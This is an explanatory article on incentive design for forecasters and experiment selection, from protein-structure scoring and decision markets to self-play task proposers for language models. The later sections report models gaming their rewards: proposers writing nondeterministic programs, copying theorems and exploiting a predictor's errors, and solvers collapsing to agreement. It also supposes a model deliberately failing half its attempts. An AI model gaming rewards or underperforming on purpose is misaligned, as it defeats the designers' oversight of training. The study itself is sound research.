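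The main score for a single protein chain, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If they are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the prediction scores about 84. The assessors rank groups mainly by how far their scores are above or below the average for the same protein, so a protein that everyone predicts well has little effect on the ranking.

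In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, far ahead of every other group. The result was convincing largely because DeepMind had not chosen the proteins and could not have looked up the answers. A company that chose its own test proteins could have picked ones that closely resemble known proteins.

The contest also shows the weakness of outside tests. Its questions come from laboratories, so they cover only proteins whose structures laboratories can determine. Many proteins change shape as they work, but the GDT score compares each prediction with one fixed shape, so a program could score very well without capturing those changes. In 2022, the organizers added categories for sets of alternative shapes, for proteins bound to small molecules, and for RNA. The leading groups in the RNA category did not rely on deep learning, the approach behind AlphaFold's success with proteins.

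### When the examiner sees only a noisy answer

Sometimes the examiner can't find out the answer in time. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) considers a firm that hires a consultant to predict whether a new product will be profitable in the long run. The firm has to pay the consultant years before it finds out, so it bases the payment on the consultant's report and on its own experiment, such as measuring early sales. The consultant decides what to investigate, and the firm can't observe the investigation.

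Xia proved that the firm can get the consultant to acquire any information that a payment could induce, even if the firm's own experiment is extremely noisy, as long as that experiment has what he calls full row rank. With two possible states of the world, this requires only that the results have different probabilities in the two states. On the device, the examiner could use the partial switch as its experiment, but not the known switch or the coin switch, because each of those behaves the same way under both rules. When the partial switch is the test, knowing the rule raises the expected log score by only 0.147 bits, so the examiner would have to multiply the payments by about 6.8 to give the agent the same incentive as a test on the deciding switch. Xia also finds that the cost can grow without limit as the noise increases.

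He also compared different experiments the firm could use, assuming that it can't fine the consultant for a wrong report. In his example, one experiment gives result 1 with a probability of 70% in the first state and 30% in the second. Another gives it with probabilities of 50% and 20%. Neither is more informative than the other for every purpose, but the first is always the cheaper way to motivate the consultant. When experiments have two results, the cheaper one is the one whose results have likelihood ratios that are further apart. The ratios are 2.33 and 0.43 for the first experiment, and 2.5 and 0.63 for the second, which are slightly closer together.

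The model assumes that the consultant learns about the product itself and knows nothing extra about the noise in the firm's experiment. A real consultant might find it easier to predict the early sales figures than the long-run profit, which would be another reason to learn only what helps predict the experiment's result.

### When forecasts decide what gets tried

A designer may want to hear the agent's forecasts before choosing an experiment. For example, a company might ask an expert how likely each of two investments is to succeed, choose the better one, and later score the forecast for that investment. It can't score the other forecast, because nobody will see how the other investment would have turned out. The expert's forecasts influence the decision, even though the company makes it.

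*Joint Scoring Rules* retells an example from a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. The decision maker always takes the action with the higher forecast and pays by the log score. An honest expert expects −1 bit, because the decision maker takes the first action. If the expert instead claims that the first action succeeds 20% of the time and forecasts the second honestly, the decision maker takes the second and the expert expects −0.81 bits. The false forecast doesn't lower the expert's score because nobody tests it.

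Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike solves this problem when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still presents this as a fixed limit and lists several ways around it, including random choice.

Scoring against a baseline changes which action the expert favours but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current public forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. The company will pay for any improvement on the public forecast, measured by a version of the Brier score. If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing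 because they improved only the forecast for solar. If the expert claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9.

The expert may also recommend the action directly, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, where the expert also forecasts the action's outcome and knows that the decision maker will follow the recommendation. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast scores 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. The expert recommends the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict, which is also why the agent on the device presses the known switch.

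Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a payment scheme never encourages an expert to make a bad recommendation, it can reward them only for accurately estimating the outcome's expected value to the decision maker, not the probability of a particular outcome. Their solution is to sell the expert shares in the project at gradually rising prices. The expert buys until the price exceeds what they think a share is worth, which reveals their estimate. Owning shares also gives them a reason to recommend the best action.

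This would be hard to apply to experiments run for knowledge. The designer would have to put a value on each possible result, and that value depends on what people learn from it. The designer would then need an information measure again, and someone's probabilities to calculate it from.

### Choosing the experiment at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proposed a remedy in 2011 that keeps the full forecasts. It works like this:

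1. The expert states a forecast for every action.
2. The decision maker gives each action $a$ a probability $d_a$, which can depend on the forecasts but is never zero.
3. A random draw picks the action.
4. The decision maker observes the outcome $y$ and pays the expert the score of the forecast for that action, divided by the action's probability:

$$S = \frac{s(p_a, y)}{d_a}.$$

An action with a 10% chance is scored only a tenth of the time, but its score then counts ten times as much. The probabilities cancel on average, so the expert's expected score is the sum of the scores for all the actions, as if the decision maker had tried every one. The expert no longer gains anything by shifting the probabilities towards an easy action.

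In their later paper, Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions were more likely to be graded, students would neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing its mark by that chance.

On the device, an agent that doesn't know the rule expects a total of $0 - 1 - 1 - 0.881 = -2.881$ bits, whatever the probabilities are. An agent that knows the rule expects −1.734 bits on average. Learning the rule is therefore worth 1.147 bits, the same as in the test on all four switches, because random choice in effect makes every switch a test question.

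The probabilities affect the variation around the average but not the average itself. The table compares a designer who is equally likely to press each switch with one who nearly always presses the deciding switch.

| | Each switch 25% | Deciding 97%, others 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment (bits) | −2.881 | −2.881 |
| Payment after the deciding switch | −4 | −1.03 |
| Payment after the coin switch | −4 | −100 |
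| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| Rounds needed to estimate the average to within 0.5 bits | 16 | about 800 |

The last row gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the standard error of the average payment to half a bit. A program that learns from these payments would need about fifty times as many rounds in the second case to measure its performance with the same precision.

The decision maker can't save money by giving unwanted actions a tiny probability either, because the largest possible payment grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a budget. Suppose an improved forecast can earn at most 1 unit for any switch before the payment is divided by that switch's probability, and the designer can afford to pay 10. Each of the four switches then needs a probability of at least 10%, and the designer can give the remaining 60%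 to the favourite, for a total of 70%.

They also proved that no payment rule can make honesty the one best policy in such a market unless every action has some chance of being taken. If an action is never tried, no result can distinguish an expert who is right about it from one who is wrong. The decision maker therefore sometimes has to take actions that look bad, and experts have to believe this will happen. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would really hire the slower of two software developers because a random draw said to. In a laboratory, the draw could select an experiment that might destroy the equipment or injure somebody.

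*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast a related outcome that the decision maker can observe for every action. The manager could give both developers a short trial task, score the forecasts of how each does, and then hire whichever looks better. This works only as well as the trial task predicts performance in the job, a weakness it shares with other outside tests.

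### Scoring two predictors against each other

With two or more predictors, the decision maker doesn't need to try bad actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives each of $n$ predictors the score of its own forecast for the chosen action $a$, minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, y) - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(p_{j,a}, y).$$

Apart from a factor of 100, this is Metaculus's Peer score, applied only to the action that somebody takes. The payments add up to zero, so nobody gains from steering towards an easy action.

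The decision maker could then judge each action by its most favourable forecast and take the one that looks best. Suppose two predictors both know the true chances, and both claim that the best action will fail. Either can earn more by telling the truth, because the decision maker will then take that action and the truthful forecast will beat the false one. If one predictor exaggerates the prospects of a bad action, the other can state the true chance and profit when the decision maker takes it. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for it are honest. The paper also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum.

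The paper includes a small experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which neural networks forecast the outcome of each action for a simulated decision maker. In ordinary training, the networks learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. They became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an initial rise. The decision maker's results also stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

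The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information, which the paper lists as a gap for later work. On the device, two predictors that are both unsure of the rule expect zero from every switch. If one knows that rule A applies, it expects to win 1 bit on the deciding switch and 0.168 bits on the partial switch. The other can avoid a loss only on the known switch and the coin switch, so both now care which switch somebody presses. Even with equal information, the score removes the reason to steer towards easy experiments without giving the predictors a reason to favour informative ones, so the designer still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

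### Experiments that rivals agree on

Rivals who believe different theories have a reason to choose an informative experiment. Suppose one scientist is certain that the device follows rule A, another is certain that it follows rule B, and each will receive the other's squared error minus their own. Both expect to gain 1 on the deciding switch, 0.16 on the partial switch and nothing on the other two, so both would agree to press the deciding switch, each thinking the other will lose.

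The agreement depends on how confident each scientist is in their own rule. If the second scientist still has to defend rule B but privately gives it only a 40% chance of being right, they expect to lose 0.2 on the deciding switch and would rather press the known one. It therefore helps to have both sides commit to an experiment and to their predictions before anyone sees a result.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this idea, which he called adversarial collaboration. Supporters of rival theories design an experiment together, usually with a neutral party, and write down in advance which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium, a large group of neuroscientists, used this method to test two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how strongly the parts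 of a system are connected as a whole, and they expect to find its basis mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and the design, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols shown on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured the participants' brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography, and electrodes that some patients already had inside their skulls for medical reasons.

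| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | At the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | In visual areas and part of the frontal cortex, but frontal areas held little information about some features |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active for as long as the image, and the second burst was mostly missing |
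| Which areas become synchronized? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Frontal and visual areas did, but there was no lasting synchrony at the back |

Each theory made some correct predictions but got at least one wrong that its own supporters had agreed to. The missing synchrony counted against integrated information theory, and the missing second burst counted against the global workspace theory. A research group testing only its own theory could have left out the question its theory was likely to get wrong.

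The experiment did not settle the dispute. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter criticizing integrated information theory and arguing that the tested predictions had little to do with its central claims. A prediction about brain scans depends on extra assumptions about where and how a theory applies to the brain, so supporters can drop those assumptions and keep the theory if the prediction fails.

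Rivals also have no reason to test what they agree on. If the device follows rule C, the two scientists declare rule A the winner after one press of the deciding switch, and neither suggests pressing the partial switch, which would show that both were wrong.

### Judging rivals by their choices alone

In the consciousness experiment, both sides had to state predictions. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an observer can tell which of two rivals knows more when neither states any predictions. In each round, one rival, the decision maker, picks an option, and the other, the adviser, recommends one. The observer sees both choices but only the result of the decision maker's. One rival has all the other's information and more, and each cares only about convincing the observer that it is better informed. His main example is a government and its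 opposition, whose proposals nobody tries out.

He looks mainly at tests that score each round and average the scores. If the decision maker and the adviser choose at the same time, one such test identifies the better-informed side in the long run. With two options, the decision maker gains the value of the result when their choices match and loses it when they differ. But this test gives the decision maker a reason to choose badly. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, a decision maker who picks the better option too often makes it easy for the adviser to avoid a match when the stakes are high. In equilibrium, the decision maker picks the better option only 10% of the time.

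Babichenko proved that every test of this kind has a similar flaw. With two options, no test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the value the decision maker could have achieved, and a coin toss already guarantees half. If one side sees the other's choice before making its own, no such test works in general, though some test does work when the adviser speaks first and the result of one option is known.

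An observer can do better by treating some rounds as tests and the rest as ordinary decisions. The test rounds could be numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so that they become rarer over time. In the other rounds, good results slightly raise the decision maker's chance of winning. This scheme identifies the better-informed side with a probability as close to 100% as the observer likes, and the decision maker achieves the full value in the long run.

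Babichenko's other solution is to have both sides forecast the result of the decision maker's chosen option, and to select the side with the smaller average squared error. But a decision maker who knew less than the adviser could still tie by always choosing an option like the known switch, which both can predict perfectly. To keep this strategy from working, the observer would have to count a tie as a win for the adviser.

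## Training one model to set tasks for another

Hiring people to write new tasks for thousands of rounds of training is expensive, so designers often train a second model to write them. In this setup, called self-play, a proposer sets tasks and a solver tries to complete them. The solver can no longer pick easy tasks, but the proposer is also trained with a reward of its own, so it learns to set whichever tasks earn it the most.

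### How designers reward the proposer

A round of self-play usually goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a task, such as a short program with an input.
2. A checker finds the correct answer, here by running the program.
3. The solver makes several attempts. The share that are correct is the solve rate, $s$.
4. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt, and the proposer earns one that depends on $s$.
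5. Training adjusts both roles to increase their rewards.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design called asymmetric self-play, which dates from 2017. The proposer earns a reward when the solver fails, so its average reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate. Trivial tasks earn the proposer nothing, which pushes it towards harder tasks as the solver improves. But impossible tasks earn it the most, and the solver learns nothing from them.

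PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains two solvers and uses the gap between their scores as the proposer's reward. There is no gap if a task is impossible, because both solvers fail, or if it is trivial, because both succeed. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for tasks that only one solver can complete.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 method for training language models on programming tasks, needs only one solver. If the solver succeeds on a fraction $s$ of its attempts at a task, the reward for setting that task is $1-s$, or 0 if $s$ is 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues give a reward of 1 for every task on which the solver succeeds in some attempts but not all. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, use $1-|2s-1|$, which is highest when half of the attempts succeed.

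The table compares these rules on four tasks. Two of the tasks have a solve rate of 0.5, one because the solver has only half learned a skill and the other because the task is to predict a coin toss. For the PAIRED rule, the second solver has fully learned the skill.

| Payment | Impossible ($s=0$) | Half-learned ($s=0.5$) | Coin toss ($s=0.5$) | Trivial ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's failures | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
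| Gap between two solvers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 for any partial success | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $1-\lvert 2s-1\rvert$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the checker tosses the coin afresh for each attempt, the solver is right half the time whatever it answers. Four of the five rules therefore give the same reward for the coin toss as for the half-learned skill, and under the last of them the coin toss counts as ideally difficult. The solver will eventually master the skill, which then stops earning a reward, but the coin toss will keep earning one forever, as it does for an agent rewarded for surprise. Absolute Zero's rule can favour more randomness. With eight attempts per task, the average reward is 0.50 for a task of predicting a coin toss and 0.53 for one of predicting the roll of an eight-sided die.

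Rewarding the gap between two solvers' scores excludes the coin toss because neither solver can predict it better than the other. On the device with four switches, if both solvers receive log scores and only one knows the rule, the average gap for each switch is its expected information gain. But if the second solver were scored on the best of eight attempts, it would almost always predict the coin toss correctly at least once, and the reward for the coin toss would again be about 0.5. This method also needs a second solver that is better at something, so if both solvers learn at the same speed, the proposer may find no gap.

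### When the proposer drifts towards ambiguous programs

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nobody filters the proposer's tasks. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, both to write Python programs and to predict their output. As proposer, it received a reward of $1-s$.

Pu and colleagues varied three things. In some runs, a filter ran each program twice and rejected it if it crashed or gave two different outputs. The solver was rewarded either for giving the correct output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same task. The proposer's reward depended on how the solver's answers compared with either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They ran seven of the eight combinations, and repeated them with a small artificial language in which every expression has exactly one answer, a whole number.

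| Filter | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Correctness | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Correctness | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

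Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the small language. Every combination with the filter improved on these scores, but every Python run without it ended near zero, even when the solver earned its reward only for correct answers.

In those last runs, the proposer had drifted towards programs whose output depends on something other than the code and the input. For example, Python may list the members of a set in a different order each time it runs, and the output of some programs depends on how Python displays decimals or on side effects. An answer that was right on one run may be wrong on the next, so rewarding correct answers no longer gives the solver useful feedback.

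Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. The results for Python support this, but in the small language a solver rewarded for correctness stayed close to its starting accuracy without any filter. The solver needs tasks with a stable answer, which either the filter or the language can provide. Running a program twice is a weak test of stability. A program that prints the result of a coin toss would pass half the time, and one that gives a different output once in 100 runs would pass 98% of the time. This filter worked in the experiment, but a proposer trained longer might learn to write programs that are only occasionally random.

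A solver rewarded for agreement can also fail by giving the same answer every time, correct or not, because that is the easiest way to earn the full reward. Without the filter, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose to about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 training steps.

This happened faster when the proposer's payment used real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote clean, well-structured programs, which made it easiest for the solver to settle on one answer. In Python, only the speed differed, and both runs ended near zero. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 38% against 18%. The finding suggests that real outputs don't help if only the proposer's reward uses them, but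 it doesn't show that they make the final result worse.

The researchers also admitted some of the rejected programs in runs where the solver was rewarded for agreement and the proposer's reward was based on its own claims. With 5% admitted, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test hardly changed. That accuracy was still 65% with a fifth of the rejected programs admitted, but fell to 0.4% with two fifths. Even then, an average over several kinds of test remained slightly above its starting value, so a designer who watched only that average would have missed the drop in Python accuracy.

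In another run, they kept the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict filter throughout. But the run that admitted 5% from the beginning ended at 67%, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

Even with the strict filter, the solver eventually stopped learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool, because the proposer had largely run out of new problems at the right level of difficulty.

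### Paying for the direction of learning

Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) presents a reward that depends on what the solver would learn. Training on a task moves the solver's weights in some direction, called the gradient. The program calculates this direction, $g$, for the proposed task and the corresponding direction, $g_{\text{ref}}$, for a set of reference problems that the designer wants the solver to do well on. The proposer receives the cosine of the angle between them:

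$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

The top of the fraction is proportional to how much a small training step on the task would reduce the solver's error on the reference problems. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients stops the proposer from getting a higher reward just by finding tasks that produce large changes. The reward is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It estimates learning progress with little computation, since the program doesn't have to train the solver on each task.

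The average reward for a coin toss should be zero under this rule. If the solver gives heads a 50% chance, learning from "heads" moves its weights in exactly the opposite direction to learning from "tails", so the rewards cancel. Impossible and trivial tasks get no alignment reward either, because the program gives it only for tasks that the solver completes sometimes but not always.

The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 made for programming. The solver trained only on programming tasks, but the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. The table gives average accuracy late in training.

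| Training | Programming tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only, no reward for the proposer | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came from training the solver at all. In mathematics, rewarding the proposer for difficulty did no better than giving it no reward, although the latter was run only once. CompassPlay's mathematics results varied across its three runs by about as much as its lead over Absolute Zero's reward, so the size of that lead is uncertain. CompassPlay also used about a third more computing time. With equal computing time, it led by 1.0 percentage points in programming and 0.7 in mathematics.

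A second experiment shows how a proposer can exploit the reference. The proposer and solver were separate models, the tasks were theorems to prove, and a program called Lean checked the proofs. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and was asked for a related one. The first theorem's proof also served as the reference, so the proposer could earn a high reward by resubmitting the same theorem under another name. Such a copy is like the known switch, because the solver has already solved it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. With a reward for difficulty, the figure was below 1%.

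The researchers discouraged near-copies by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differed from the old one's. The share of near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from the 60th round on. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward alone, and it had needed 40% less computing time to reach 2,010. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty. The researchers ran each method only once, so these differences may not be reliable.

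### Tasks that the proposer has carried out itself

Liu and colleagues avoid impossible tasks by making the proposer complete each task before the solver tries it. Their agents work in simulated environments, such as a household described in text or a set of phone apps. The proposer explores for a while, announces a task and carries it out. The program saves the final state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches the same state from the same starting point. The proposer can also mark subtasks, and a solver that fails the task gets credit for the share of subtasks it completed.

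The two roles train in turns, with one fixed while the other learns. Besides the reward for difficulty, the proposer earns a bonus for each subtask and each type of action it uses. It can therefore still earn some reward for a valid task that the solver always or never completes.

A demonstration proves that a task is possible, but not that it is repeatable. If the proposer tossed a coin, got heads and set "toss heads" as the task, the solver would succeed half the time and the proposer would receive the full difficulty reward. The method's filter checks, for example, that the objects named in the task appeared in the demonstration, but it doesn't repeat the actions to check that they lead to the same state. This matters little where the same actions always have the same effect. In a noisy laboratory, the lack of a repeat check could lead the proposer to set tasks that depend on luck.

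In the simulated household environment, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 17% to 85%. The best competing self-play method reached 66%, and training on tasks written by people reached 96%. In the simulated phone apps, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 60%, close to the 63% from training on human-written tasks.

The demonstrations seem to matter. In a simulated science environment, an agent trained on tasks its proposer wrote without exploring completed only 5% of test tasks, slightly fewer than the untrained model. In that version, the program treated the solver's most common final state as correct. Requiring a demonstration raised success to 25%, and adding subtasks raised it to 43%.

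### One set of weights in both roles

An outside test works because the examiner gains nothing from the agent's answers. In much of this research, including Absolute Zero and the study by Pu and colleagues, the proposer and the solver are one model with two sets of instructions. Training the solver then also changes the proposer, and both are likely to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues, whose proposer and solver also shared weights, argue that the proposer's answer to its own question is therefore no more trustworthy than the solver's. For arithmetic and algebra, they instead treated the solver's most common answer as correct. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%, so this can work when the model is usually right already. But the answers all come from the same model, so comparing them can't reveal an error it makes consistently.

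The reward rules determine whether the proposer and solver can settle on tasks that reward both. If the solver's reward is $s$ and the proposer's is $1-s$, one can gain only what the other loses. If the solver is instead rewarded for agreement among its answers, both can get the maximum reward of 1. This happens when the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, because its answers all agree and the proposer is rewarded for the failed attempts. Pu and colleagues found almost exactly this solver behaviour in their unfiltered Python runs, where agreement approached 100% and accuracy approached zero. Training each role on its own reward is enough to produce this outcome, without a plan or any communication between them.

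Shared weights could also, in principle, lead a model to fail on purpose. With the payment $1-|2s-1|$, the two rewards add up to 1.5 if the solver succeeds half the time and only 1 if it always succeeds, so a model trained to maximize the total would do best by deliberately failing half of its attempts. The training methods described here don't encourage this, because they reward each of the solver's attempts separately, and a deliberate failure earns less than a success.

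Giving each role its own weights removes that danger but not the others. In the theorem experiment, the proposer learned to copy even though it was a separate model. Two separate models could settle on the same wrong answer if one earned reward for agreement and the other for failures. Checking answers by running a program or verifying a proof prevents the models from earning reward for wrong answers, as long as the answer is stable. Such checks don't stop the proposer from setting tasks that are correct but worthless.

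### Proposers of research experiments

Checking the answer is much harder when each task is a real experiment. In automated AI research, a proposer suggests a change to how a language model trains, and testing whether it helps may take many hours on expensive chips. Researchers have therefore tried using another language model, called a research world model, to predict the result.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions against 2,653 real experiments. Claude Opus 5 predicted from a description of each proposed change how much it would improve the model. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the real results was 0.51 without records of earlier experiments and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In tests with records only from other settings, the correlation rose from 0.63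 to 0.73. Records helped much more than extra reasoning. In one setting, raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

The predictions were also useful for choosing experiments. When the model picked three of 16 candidates using records from other settings, the average loss from missing the best candidate was 52% smaller than when it had no records. But Wang and colleagues did not train the proposer of those candidates on the predictions, so their results don't show what happens when a proposer learns which experiments the predictor rates highly.

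Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They estimated that rewarding it based on real results would take about 25,600 experiments and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6 Sol use the records of 100 real experiments to predict how much improvement each proposal would bring, and trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to make proposals with high predicted improvement.

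When the records stayed fixed, the proposer exploited the predictor's errors. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128, it did so only 37% of the time, worse than guessing. One cause was a proposed change to how much text a small model called NanoChat processes between updates to its weights, which none of the 100 records covered. The predictor gave the change a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real value was about −1.46, meaning it made NanoChat worse. The share of NanoChat proposals that included the change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64.

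Lin and colleagues corrected the predictor by occasionally running some of the proposals it rated highest and adding the real results to its records. The first round of real experiments included seven with the NanoChat change, five of which made the model worse. The predicted reward for the change then fell to −1.66, and its share of proposals fell to 8% by step 64. At step 128, the predictor with updated records still ranked 61% of pairs correctly. With only its original records, it ranked 44% correctly on the same proposals, so the new results kept it useful.

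The choice of which proposals to run made a large difference. With three rounds of corrections and 200 real experiments in total, the trained proposer's suggestions improved ordinary language models by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. When the researchers picked the proposals for each correction at random, the average was 10.8. Random selection missed the NanoChat change in the first round. The second round included it, but the proposer responded slowly, and the change's share still peaked at 80% shortly afterwards. Random selection also added a misleading record of a change that helped one version of a model called OLMo but harmed others. By step 96, the proposer included that change in 53% of its proposals for OLMo models it hadn't trained on.

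The corrected proposer did better overall than GPT-6 Sol, whose suggestions brought an average improvement of 6.5. On NanoChat, however, the corrected proposer's suggestions still made the model slightly worse on average, while GPT-6 Sol's suggestions improved it slightly when GPT-6 Sol had 300 records to consult.

Running the highest-rated proposals corrects predictions that are too high, but it rarely corrects those that are too low. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a good change will fail, the proposer learns to avoid it, so the change is unlikely to be tested. The proposer is also rewarded mainly for predicted improvement, with only a small bonus for variety. It would therefore receive little reward for an experiment that would probably fail but teach the researchers a great deal about how these models train.
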